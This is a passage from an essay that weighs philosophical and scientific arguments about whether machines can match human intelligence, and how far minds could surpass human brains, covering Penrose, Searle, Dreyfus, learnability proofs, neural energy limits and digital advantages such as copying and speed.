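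For this to work, quantum superpositions in the brain would have to last long enough to affect thought. A superposition is a combination of two states, such as a neuron firing and not firing. Contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, and Tegmark (2000), in *Why the brain is probably not a quantum computer*, calculated how quickly this would happen.

A neuron fires when sodium ions rush in through its membrane. Tegmark considered a nerve fibre 10 centimetres long and a hundredth of a millimetre thick, with insulation covering all but a thousandth of its surface. He estimated from the change in voltage that about a million ions enter when it fires. In a superposition of firing and not firing, each ion would be both inside and outside the membrane, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. A single collision with a water molecule or another ion is enough to destroy the superposition,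 because the collision leaves a trace of where the ion was. With a million ions, such a collision happens almost immediately.

Tegmark calculated that superpositions in neurons and microtubules would survive for about 10<sup>−13</sup> to 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds. The relevant brain processes take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, which is at least ten billion times longer. Scott Hagan, Stuart Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had not modelled the process Penrose and Hameroff proposed. They calculated survival times of 10 to 100 millionths of a second for microtubules, and suggested ways in which cells might protect the superpositions for longer. Even if they are right, Penrose still needs the new physics, and the main reason to expect it is the argument from Gödel.

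Unlike Lucas, Penrose has also backed predictions about what particular programs would fail to do. In 2017 the Penrose Institute published a chess position "designed to be unsolvable for computers", according to *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?*, a news story on Chess.com. Black has far more pieces, including three bishops, but cannot break through if White plays sensibly. People were supposed to see this quickly, but after five minutes the chess program Stockfish still rated Black ahead by the equivalent of 28 pawns.

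Programs nevertheless played the position well when people made them try it. In an explanation quoted by Futility Closet (2020), a website of puzzles and curiosities, Penrose conceded that they "played correctly and achieved a draw", but maintained that they did not understand the position. He may be right, but a draw was still the best result available.

Mathematics is a more important test, since Penrose thought that mathematical understanding in particular was beyond computation. AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This makes it much less plausible that discovering mathematics at the highest level requires a non-computable process, though it doesn't contradict Lucas, who never denied that machines could find proofs. Even if brains did use such a process, engineers could try to use it too, as Chalmers points out.

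### The Chinese room

John Searle accepted from the start that a computer might behave just like a person. In a 1980 article, he imagined a man who speaks English but knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese through a slot. The man looks up the symbols by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out Chinese answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding any of the conversation.

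Searle argued that a computer is in the same position as the man. A program works on symbols by their form (syntax), whereas a mind grasps what they mean (semantics). The man can follow the whole program without learning what any symbol means, so Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. He thought understanding depends on causal powers of the brain that a program lacks, but he did not rule out that an artificial machine with equivalent powers could understand.

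The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, leave the room and do all the work in his head, and he would still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two systems, and that the English-speaking one would have no access to what the other understands. Both sides can keep their positions because they have not agreed on what would count as understanding.

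Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues instead that the rulebook must contain rules that generalise. A Chinese speaker could ask for the product of any two numbers, and no finite book can list every product, so the book must contain a method for multiplying that works even on numbers its author never considered. The same is true of short conversations. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>400</sup> possible strings of 100 words, while the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so no book could hold a separate answer for each string.

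Choi regards this ability to generalise from a fixed description as knowledge, at least where answers can be correct or incorrect. Searle could accept everything about the rulebook and still deny that Choi has described understanding. The exchange shows that the room needs much more than a list of stock answers, and that its abilities are real. If the room answers medical questions better than any doctor, a patient should follow its advice whether or not anyone inside understands that advice.

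The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on being alive. Brains have to keep the body within the narrow limits in which it can survive, and he thinks experience grows out of this regulation, which extends down to the chemistry of cells. Computers do nothing like this. But Seth allows that machines could become very intelligent without ever being conscious.

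### Skill, bodies and relevance

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, did make an argument about ability. When he published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, most AI researchers were trying to program machines with explicit facts and rules. Dreyfus drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger to argue that everyday skill doesn't work this way. An experienced driver sees when to brake without consulting rules, because years of practice have trained her body and her perception. A machine with a list of rules has to work out which ones apply, and if it needs further rules for that, it has to work out when those apply too.

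The computer scientist David Chapman gives a more everyday example in *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can’t Dance* (Nautilus, 2016). A spoonful of blueberry jam has no definite shape, and the squashed berries move differently from the liquid around them. People make breakfast without first calculating all this. Chapman had proved in the 1980s that no feasible general method could let a robot plan for every contingency. He concluded that human-level AI might be possible in principle but that none of the methods of the time was likely to achieve it.

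Dreyfus's argument has held up well as an objection to hand-written rules, which never produced anything like common sense. The systems that replaced them learn from examples, and their knowledge is spread over billions of adjustable numbers rather than written as rules. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, saw early on that neural networks avoided part of the objection, but they still doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had a body and needs much like ours.

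The evidence is against the claim that intelligence needs a living body, at least for work that consists of words and symbols. Language models have learned to write, program and give advice without having one. People with bodies wrote the text the models learned from, but that means only that a machine can pick up second-hand whatever bodies contribute.

Machines have been slower to pass the harder test of physical skill. In 2016 Chapman described dancing and making breakfast as "well beyond the state of the art" for robots. Humanoid robots performed a prepared dance routine in China's televised New Year gala in January 2025, but Chapman had been interested in dancing as a continuous response to a partner. Later that year the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens in homes it had not been trained in, though it made a fair number of mistakes. These machines have bodies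 but are not alive, and Dreyfus's argument gives no reason why a body would have to be alive.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, try to provide one. They start by distinguishing small worlds from large ones. Chess is a small world, whose rules define the pieces, moves and goals. Organisms live in a large world, with no complete list of what might matter. What does matter also depends on the organism. A porpoise and a single-celled paramecium both swim in water, but for something as small as a paramecium, water is like thick syrup that it has to drill through. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to pick out the relevant features of its situation.

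They argue that no algorithm could fully capture this step. Nobody can list in advance all the features that might be relevant, because the set has no definite boundary and its members share no property. If a program searches for the relevant features, something must first determine where to search, which is another problem of the same kind. Rules of thumb don't escape the regress, because a program must recognise what sort of situation it is in before it can choose one.

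Organisms can tell what is relevant, Jaeger and colleagues say, because they have goals of their own. A living cell constantly rebuilds itself, using enzymes to drive the reactions that make its parts, including more enzymes. If this stops, the cell dies, so some things are good or bad for the cell itself, and that makes them relevant to it. A computer does not maintain itself in this way, and any purpose it has comes from outside. They conclude that cognition is "not computational" at its core.

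It is unclear how much this would prevent a machine from doing. Jaeger and colleagues write that algorithms cannot truly improvise, or solve problems that their rules do not already cover "explicitly or implicitly". They accept, though, that an algorithm could superficially mimic the process of picking out what is relevant. They argue that a formal description will always leave something out, but a machine does not need a complete theory of relevance to find the relevant facts as often as people do, and people often miss them.

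If choosing what to attend to always required an earlier choice, the regress would stop organisms as well as machines. Organisms must therefore have some mechanism that responds to certain features and not others without a prior choice, and evolution and experience have shaped it to work fairly well. Training can shape such a mechanism in a machine. A present-day AI system asked to find out why a large program crashes usually has to decide which of thousands of files to read, and it often finds the fault. Jaeger and colleagues could say that its training had implicitly supplied the frame. But evolution has supplied ours in the same sense, so having an implicitly supplied frame does not separate machines from organisms.

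The point about goals is stronger. A machine that wants nothing may have no reason to act until someone gives it a task. This makes it different from an animal, but Tegmark's definition of intelligence allows for that difference, as his example of a household robot shows.

### Minds as complex systems

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, argues that machines cannot reach human-level performance. Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers can only run mathematical models, so artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities, would need a good enough mathematical model of the human mind. They think such a model is impossible because the mind and body together form a complex system, and mathematics cannot model such systems well enough to reproduce their behavior.

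They contrast complex systems with simpler ones such as the solar system or an engine, whose behaviour people can calculate from a few fixed laws. The parts of a complex system change one another as they interact, and the way they interact changes too. The system constantly takes in energy, depends on its surroundings, and can magnify a tiny difference into a large one. They think learning from data doesn't solve the problem. A neural network finds patterns in past examples, which are reliable only while new cases resemble the old ones, but a complex system keeps producing new kinds of behaviour.

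Much of this is right about prediction. Nobody can forecast a year ahead what a particular person will say or what the weather will be on a particular day. But a weather model can still simulate realistic weather. Similarly, a machine can hold a good conversation by saying something sensible, without predicting what some actual person would have said. People do this all the time without being able to model one another's brains.

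The assumption that a machine must model the human mind is also doubtful. As Tegmark pointed out, people built aeroplanes without first learning to build mechanical birds. Landgrebe and Smith might answer that flying is one well-defined task and general intelligence is not. That would be a good answer if every ability needed a separate design, but researchers now train single systems that can translate, write programs, and discuss law or medicine.

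Their view was easiest to test on conversation. In a 2019 paper, *There Is No Artificial General Intelligence*, they argued that it is mathematically impossible to program a machine to master human dialogue in its full generality, although a machine could cope in restricted settings. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, judges chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to adopt a human persona, the judges chose it 73 percent of the time. A five-minute chat does not test dialogue in its full generality, so the result does not strictly refute the claim. But the conversations were not restricted to any topic, and the argument gave no reason to expect machines to get so far.

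### A proof that learning is intractable

Someone could accept that the mind is a computation and still believe that nobody could ever find the right program. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved something close to this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to create a human-like AI by machine learning. Her data has no errors or bias, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

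The data are pairs of a situation *s* and something that a person might do in it. Both are strings of bits, and *n* is the maximum length of a situation. For each situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the smaller set of human-like ones. Dr. Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

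The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by chance. If 4 out of 256 possible behaviours are human-like, that probability is 1 in 64. The program must beat chance by a margin *ε*(*n*) that may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time, and her chance of finding one may shrink in the same way.

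This is a very low bar, which is supposed to make the result stronger. The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples of bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable under a standard assumption of complexity theory, meaning that the work grows so fast with the length of the strings that no computer could do it for long ones.

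Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the program it produced on new examples. If the program did noticeably better than chance, a perfect program must exist, and if enough attempts produced no such result, almost certainly no perfect program exists. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such learning method exists.

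Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof changes the source of the data halfway through. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof requires one that works on almost any data that a computer could generate efficiently, including data in which each label comes from a cryptographic function designed to hide any pattern. Researchers have known since the 1980s that no method can learn all such data, but this does not show that human behaviour is equally hard to learn.

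Guerzhoy illustrates this with photographs instead of human behaviour. The same proof would apply to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, although networks learned to classify those years ago. It would even apply to telling whether a picture is lighter or darker than a medium grey. Such tasks can be learned because the data have structure and engineers can choose methods that suit it. For example, networks that look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture learn to recognise objects much more easily than methods that don't.

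A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including cryptographic ones, so human behaviour must contain some of these unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy answers that people usually do such work on paper, and that learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If someone deliberately leaves the steps out, the task may be impossible to learn, but it is no longer a natural one. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-level AI is learnable. But van Rooij and colleagues never proved that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, so their theorem leaves the question open.

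They still used the theorem to predict that performance "cannot scale up" to situations of real human complexity, and that any AI system of the next few decades would almost certainly fail to capture even one broad capacity such as language or reasoning. They wrote that such systems, however much they improved, would be "wrong in exponentially many situations". Van Rooij and Guest continued their criticism in a 2026 article for psychologists, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. A page from Radboud University, where van Rooij works, quotes her warning that researchers can't treat AI as "a cheat code".

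Language models have made these predictions hard to defend. A model can now read a document of several hundred pages and give a sensible answer to a question about it most of the time. This is far better than chance, since almost all possible strings of letters would be nonsense as an answer, and the model achieves it in situations with a very long description. If human behaviour were as patternless as the proof requires, the models should have failed at far shorter texts, although no experiment can refute a theorem about what happens as *n* grows without limit.

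Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that AI systems do not think as people do. Careful tests often reveal odd mistakes that no person would make. However, their theorem is about resembling people, and a machine can be very capable without doing so. In 2017 the program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself, without any examples of human play.

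## The case that humans are far below the best possible mind

People who accept step 5, that humans are far below the best possible mind, mostly argue from two facts. Natural selection built the human brain under constraints that engineers don't have to accept, and computers can do some things that no brain can, such as pass on everything they have learned to an exact copy. Few opponents dispute either fact, but they disagree about how much room for improvement the facts leave.

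### Conditions that engineers can ignore

Tegmark compared birds with aircraft to show that engineers need not understand the brain before building intelligence, but the comparison also supports the claim that humans are far below the best possible mind. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he said that a bird, besides flying, must assemble itself, heal its own injuries, and consist of the few kinds of atoms that are abundant in nature, such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. It must also use very little energy to fly, because many animals starve. Boeing and Airbus can ignore most of these conditions. Brains have to meet them too, and Tegmark says a human brain runs on 25 watts (20 is the more usual figure). He is therefore confident that there are much easier ways to build human-level intelligence.

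Flight shows what engineers gain and lose by dropping such conditions. In 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit flew 13,560 kilometres nonstop from Alaska to Tasmania in 11 days. An airliner covers that distance in about 15 hours with hundreds of people on board, but it burns many tonnes of fuel, and no aircraft as light as a godwit can fly nearly as far. Birds may be close to the best possible flying machine that weighs half a kilogram and runs on its own fat, but they are far slower than the fastest flying machines possible.

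Removing a constraint never makes the best possible design worse, since the old design is still allowed. It improves the best design only if the constraint was limiting performance. Being made of carbon, for example, is not what makes birds slower than airliners, since about half of a Boeing 787's structure by weight is carbon-fibre composite. To judge how far brains fall short of the best possible mind, we need to know which constraints limited them.

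*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) suggests testing any supposed improvement to people by asking why they have not already evolved to have it. The question, which first appeared in *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008), a chapter on medical enhancement, is meant to restrain optimism. If nobody can answer it, the improvement may well have a hidden drawback.

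There are several good explanations for why evolution may not have given us more capable brains, even if we would benefit from them today. One is that living conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, or 60 percent in newborns. When food was scarce, a slightly more capable brain that needed much more food could have done more harm than good. Most people in rich countries now have enough food to benefit from such a brain.

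Another answer is that natural selection could not have produced the improvement. Organisms probably could not have evolved high-performance silicon chips, even if chips would have been useful. Selection also works by small steps, each of which usually has to be beneficial on its own. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the appendix, which people might once have been better off without. A smaller appendix is more likely to become inflamed, so there may be no gradual way to lose it. Selection is also slow. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent needs about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 percent of a population to half of it. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, most of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed.

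Natural selection favors whatever abilities help an animal leave descendants. Seeing, walking and reading other people's moods have affected survival for a very long time, so brains may do these things nearly as well as brains can. Writing and formal mathematics are only a few thousand years old, so selection has had little time to improve our ability to do them. If minds can be much better than ours, the gap is more likely to be in tasks like these.

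The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015) drew a bolder conclusion in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*. He wrote that evolution has explored only "a tiny and special subset" of all possible programs, so people could build minds that notice relationships no brain has noticed. But the same essay gives a reason to doubt that a single method could be best at everything. According to Tooby's iron law, a program that makes its owner intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others, because a small program can fit a vast universe only by discarding nearly all the information. Intelligence then grows by adding more specialised programs and working out when to use each. On this view, a machine with room for more programs than a brain can hold could still be much more intelligent than people, although it would always have blind spots.

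### The first species to build a civilisation

Bostrom also makes an argument that does not depend on the details of the brain. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* (quoted on organism.earth), he called humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". In his view, humans filled that role because they got there first, not because they were well adapted to it.

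The reasoning depends on timing. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years. Farming began around 12,000 years ago, and cities, writing and science followed too quickly for genes to have changed the brain very much. If civilisation starts soon after a species becomes just intelligent enough for it, and then develops far faster than brains evolve, the people living in it should still be close to the minimum intelligence it requires. Similarly, the first powered aeroplane could barely fly, covering only 37 metres on its first flight.

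The argument's weak point is the phrase "soon after". *Homo sapiens* had existed for nearly 300,000 years before anyone farmed, and Neanderthals, whose brains were as large as ours, never farmed. Farming must have required something besides a large brain, perhaps a stable climate or enough people living close together. If so, humans could have passed the minimum long before they made use of it.

Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, doubts that there was a race towards higher intelligence for humans to win. The evidence for a general trend is weak, and where brains did get bigger there were many exceptions. Vision, flight and echolocation each evolved several times, and tool use, complex social life and elaborate communication are fairly common among animals. Arold reasons that if human-like intelligence were simply useful and hard to develop, some other species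 should have developed it too. He suggests that it is a disadvantage under most conditions, partly because of the emotional and social complexity it requires.

If Arold is right, the first species to build a civilisation was one that could cope with being so intelligent, and it may have had more intelligence than building one required. Both this suggestion and Bostrom's argument are hard to test with only one example. Even if Bostrom's argument succeeds, it only places humans near the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilisation, and doesn't establish how far intelligence could exceed that minimum.

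### What limits a brain made of cells

Textbooks long said the human brain has 100 billion neurons, a figure nobody could trace to a study. In 2009 a team that included the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel turned four men's brains into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, counted samples of it and estimated an average of 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that four brains is a very small sample. The data are consistent with an average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion, and a later count of five women's brains gave 61 to 73 billion. Goriely finds no clear explanation for the difference, and no evidence that sex accounts for it.

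The main finding holds despite this uncertainty. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain follows the same rules as other primate brains, with the mass and the share of neurons in the cerebral cortex expected of a primate with that many neurons. Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. Apparently, getting from apes to people did not take a new type of organ. If tripling the number of neurons made language and science possible, tripling it again might allow further abilities.

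But neuron counts are an unreliable guide to ability. African elephants have around 257 billion neurons, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. According to *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, the evidence that more neurons mean better cognition is ambiguous even for primates. Researchers found such an effect in guppies bred for different brain sizes, but not in laboratory mice.

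Neurons also use a lot of energy. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel found that a brain's energy use rises in direct proportion to its number of neurons. Each billion neurons uses about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 86 billion in a human brain need about 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts. Doubling the number of neurons would double the energy needed. Herculano-Houzel and Karina Fonseca-Azevedo calculated in 2012 that people living on raw food, as apes do, would have to spend more than nine hours a day feeding to support their brains and bodies. They thought cooking had solved the problem. Arold replies that many animals could have found some way around it, such as richer food or better foraging. An engineer would hardly face this problem, since the same energy from a wall socket costs about ten cents a day in the United States.

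*Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* also lists harder wiring among the drawbacks of a bigger brain. If every neuron had to connect to every other, doubling the neurons would quadruple the connections. Large brains avoid this by connecting each neuron to a smaller share of the rest, but their signals still have to travel farther.

Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but they take up a lot of space. In a fibre without insulation, speed rises only with the square root of thickness. To double the speed, the fibre has to be four times as thick, which takes sixteen times the volume. With insulation, speed rises in proportion to thickness, so doubling it takes only four times the volume. Thinner fibres would save space, but electrical noise limits how thin they can be. Neurons signal by opening tiny channels in their membranes, and these channels sometimes open at random. In a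 very thin fibre, one stray opening can set off a false signal. Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin calculated in 2005 that fibres much thinner than a tenth of a micrometre would be too noisy to use, and the thinnest fibres in real brains are about that size. The science writer Douglas Fox described these trade-offs in a 2011 article, *The Limits of Intelligence*, and suggested that physics may prevent human brains from evolving to be much more powerful.

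The birth canal is the most famous limit on brain size and the most disputed. On the traditional account, walking upright requires a narrow pelvis, so babies have to be born while their heads still fit through it. In 2012 the anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued that the mother's metabolism sets the date of birth instead. People can sustain only about two to two and a half times their resting energy use, and women are close to that late in pregnancy. Dunsworth's team also calculated that a pelvis about three centimetres wider would let through a baby whose brain was as mature as a newborn chimpanzee's, and they saw no good evidence that the extra width would make walking much harder. Difficult births are common enough that the pelvis probably matters as well. Either way, the limit applies to the head at birth, and human brains do most of their growing afterwards.

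### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people act at only about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. The figure measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026). A fast typist hits ten keys a second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Hitting a key slightly harder doesn't count because it doesn't change the text.

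People take in information slowly even when they don't have to move their fingers. In one sport, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> arrangements, or about 2<sup>65</sup>, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Someone who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. The light-sensitive cells that work in daylight can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second from one eye, and a typical American home can download 262 million (The New York Times, 2024).

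The figure of 10 is rough. In Zheng and Meister's own table, the rates for reading, speech and object recognition range from 28 to 50 bits per second. The figure may also leave out much of what brains do. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the question, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, recorded ten times a second. The calculation also assumes that every joint can take any position at any moment. A walker's joints move together in a regular pattern, so the true rate must be lower.

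For step 5, the estimate's main problem is that it measures how fast people make choices and ignores how good the choices are. A chess player with 32 legal moves makes a choice worth at most 5 bits, whether it takes a second or ten minutes, and so does a program that beats every human in the same position. The estimate is good evidence that machines can take in and give out information much faster than people, but it doesn't show whether they can think better.

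This limit on communication may even have helped people. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people have to form deep models of the world and of one another because they can exchange so little, while machines that can exchange everything may never need to. The researchers reply that AI models trained on human writing seem to pick up at least some human abstractions, but they are unsure whether that is enough.

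Nobody knows why the human rate is so low. Meister told Scientific American that it is "a deep mystery" why people cannot have a thousand thoughts in parallel. In the same article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador said that neural engineering may never get round the limit. If it can't, connecting a brain to a computer would not give a person a computer's speed.

### How far genes could go

The physicist Stephen Hsu argued in 2014 that genetic engineering could produce people far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, even though the limits on wiring and energy suggest that brains have little room to improve. Thousands of genetic variants each raise or lower intelligence very slightly. Suppose there are 10,000 of them with equal effects, and everyone has an even chance of getting the favourable version of each. The average person has 5,000 favourable versions. The standard deviation,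 the usual measure of how much people differ, is half the square root of 10,000, which is 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 5,000 above average, or 100 standard deviations. One standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ test, so Hsu wrote of IQs above 1,000, though he accepted that the meaning of such a score was unclear.

The arithmetic is correct, and it shows how little of the possible range people have explored. Under these assumptions, even the luckiest of the 100 billion or so people who have ever lived would have had only about 5,300 of the favourable versions. But the arithmetic also assumes that the effects keep adding up, and researchers have measured them only in people who are mostly within a few standard deviations of the average. The same calculation for height, which also depends on thousands of variants whose effects roughly add up, gives a person almost nine metres tall,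 whose bones would break.

Breeders have pushed some animal traits far beyond their earlier range. At eight weeks, a modern meat chicken weighs more than four times as much as a 1950s breed did, but such birds often have leg and heart problems. Genetic variants that raise intelligence could also have harmful side effects, and some may be linked to test scores only through family background. An IQ of 1,000 is therefore not a serious prediction. Still, someone with many more favourable variants than anyone has ever had would plausibly be more able than anyone so far.

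Even if Hsu is wrong and brains are close to the best that biology allows, minds made of other materials could still be far better. The thinnest nerve fibres cannot get much thinner because they depend on protein channels that open at random, but the wires in a computer chip have no such channels. A brain also depends on what a mother can supply before birth, a constraint that computers don't have. Evidence that the brain is well made for a living organ therefore doesn't count against step 5, but it doesn't prove step 5 either, because chips have their own limits.

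### What digital machines can do that brains cannot

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces much of human thinking to limits on time, computation and communication. Nobody gets a million hours of experience, so people have to learn from few examples. Early humans who had to see thousands of tigers to recognise one would not have survived. The language model GPT-3, by contrast, was trained on over 400 billion words and pieces of words, roughly what someone would say in 5,000 years of nonstop talking.

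People also have only one brain each, with fixed processing power, so they break problems into manageable parts. The fastest human solvers of Rubik's cube need about 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet. Computers have found a solution of at most 20 moves for every arrangement, but storing these solutions takes a gigantic table. People also cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, so they rely on language, teaching and writing.

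Machines need not share these limits, but Griffiths does not conclude that they will think better. He argues that the limits are the reason people learn quickly and divide problems up sensibly, so a machine without them might do neither. It would have a different "flavor" of intelligence. Lacking these human strengths is a disadvantage where data are scarce, as in cosmology, but a machine can do very well without them where data and computing power are plentiful.

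Some of the differences come from hardware. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an extract from Bostrom's 2014 book, puts the top firing rate of a neuron at about 200 times a second. A brain therefore cannot do much more than a hundred steps in a row each second, although it does a huge number of things at once. A microprocessor goes through about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times the neuron's rate. But a computer needs many cycles to imitate one neuron firing, so a machine would not necessarily think ten million times faster.

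Nerve signals travel at 120 metres per second at most, and light at 300 million. Faster signals allow a mind to be larger. Suppose any two parts of a mind must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, which leaves 5 milliseconds each way. The fastest nerve signal covers 60 centimetres in 5 milliseconds, so a brain could be at most 60 centimetres across, with a volume of 0.11 cubic metres. The practical limit is lower, because most nerve fibres are much slower than the fastest ones. Light in an optical fibre covers about 1,000 kilometres in the same time, so an electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet.

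Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put more weight on how machines share what they learn. Suppose 10,000 copies of a network each read different documents. Each copy works out how to adjust its connections to predict its own documents better. The copies then average their adjustments, and every copy applies the average, so each one learns from documents that only the others have read. People have to share what they know through words, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries only about a hundred bits. Copies of a network with a trillion connections can share trillions of bits in one exchange, though much of that is redundant.

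The method works because the copies are identical, so the same adjustment has the same effect in each. No two brains have the same wiring, so a list of one person's connection strengths would be useless to anyone else. For a similar reason, Bostrom did not expect the first brain emulations to be able to swap memories. Machines therefore need a common format to have this advantage, and running a mind on a computer would not be enough to provide it.

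### Faster, more numerous or better

Many of these advantages would let a machine do the same thinking faster or in more copies. Bostrom's book treats thinking that is better in kind separately. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, explains that a speed superintelligence does what a person could do but faster, while a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, even if it is no faster.

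The table below sorts the main advantages in this way. The first six come from Genewein and colleagues, who chose them because they grow with more computing power. The last two come from Bostrom.

| Advantage of digital machines | What it allows | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fast input and output | Reading several books in seconds | Faster thinking |
| Fast internal processing | More steps of reasoning before a deadline | Faster thinking |
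| Large working memory and storage | Considering a whole problem at once | Possibly better thinking |
| Moving between computers | Outlasting any one machine and using better ones | Faster and longer work |
| Exact copying | Many fully trained workers at once | More copies |
| Sharing experience | Learning from what every copy has seen | More copies, each with wider knowledge |
| Easy editing | Testing many changes to a mind | A way to search for better thinking |
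| New specialised parts and methods | Skill in fields for which brains have no special machinery | Better thinking |

Running faster or in more copies helps an AI a lot when a job divides into parts or its answers are easy to check. Genewein and colleagues mention a program of 500,000 lines that AI translated into another programming language in under two weeks. They calculate that if available computing power, allowing for better algorithms, keeps growing about tenfold a year for a decade, people could run ten billion copies of an AI for each one they can run today, though larger models would probably use up some of that growth. By Tegmark's definition, a machine that meets a deadline no person could meet is better at reaching that goal, even if each of its thoughts is ordinary.

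*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point about power. It states that physics permits minds that think at least tens of thousands of times faster than people, and that a strong advantage in just one or two respects might be decisive. Such advantages would make machines formidable, but would not show that they could understand anything people cannot.

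In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever arrive at a human insight. Presumably it would not, and a chimpanzee with a thousand years to think would not prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Such examples are the best evidence that minds differ in kind as well as in speed. Yet the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, so a difference in kind can apparently come from having more of the same parts, provided they work together as one mind. We cannot tell from the comparison with apes whether another such step exists above humans.

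People can hold only about four or five items in working memory at a time. Bostrom suggests that a mind with more room might intuitively grasp some relationships that people can follow only by slow calculation. A mind could also surpass ours by having specialised machinery for more tasks. Recognising the objects in a room takes a massive amount of computation, but it feels effortless because parts of the brain are devoted to it, whereas textbook geometry feels hard. A machine with parts equally well suited to engineering or programming might do those as easily as people see.

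How far such improvements could go is much harder to estimate than the gains from speed and copying. In an earlier essay, also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) wrote that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter more than processing power and memory but were harder to predict. Tegmark expects self-improving machines to stop improving only at the limits of physics, many orders of magnitude above humans. In their interview, Wiblin replied that each improvement might be harder to find than the last, so progress could level off sooner, though perhaps still well above people. Genewein and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to level off around the human level, at least if one counts what many AI systems can do together. The speed and number of those systems could be enough to support that judgement, so it leaves open how much better a single mind could think.

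## The case that little lies above human intelligence

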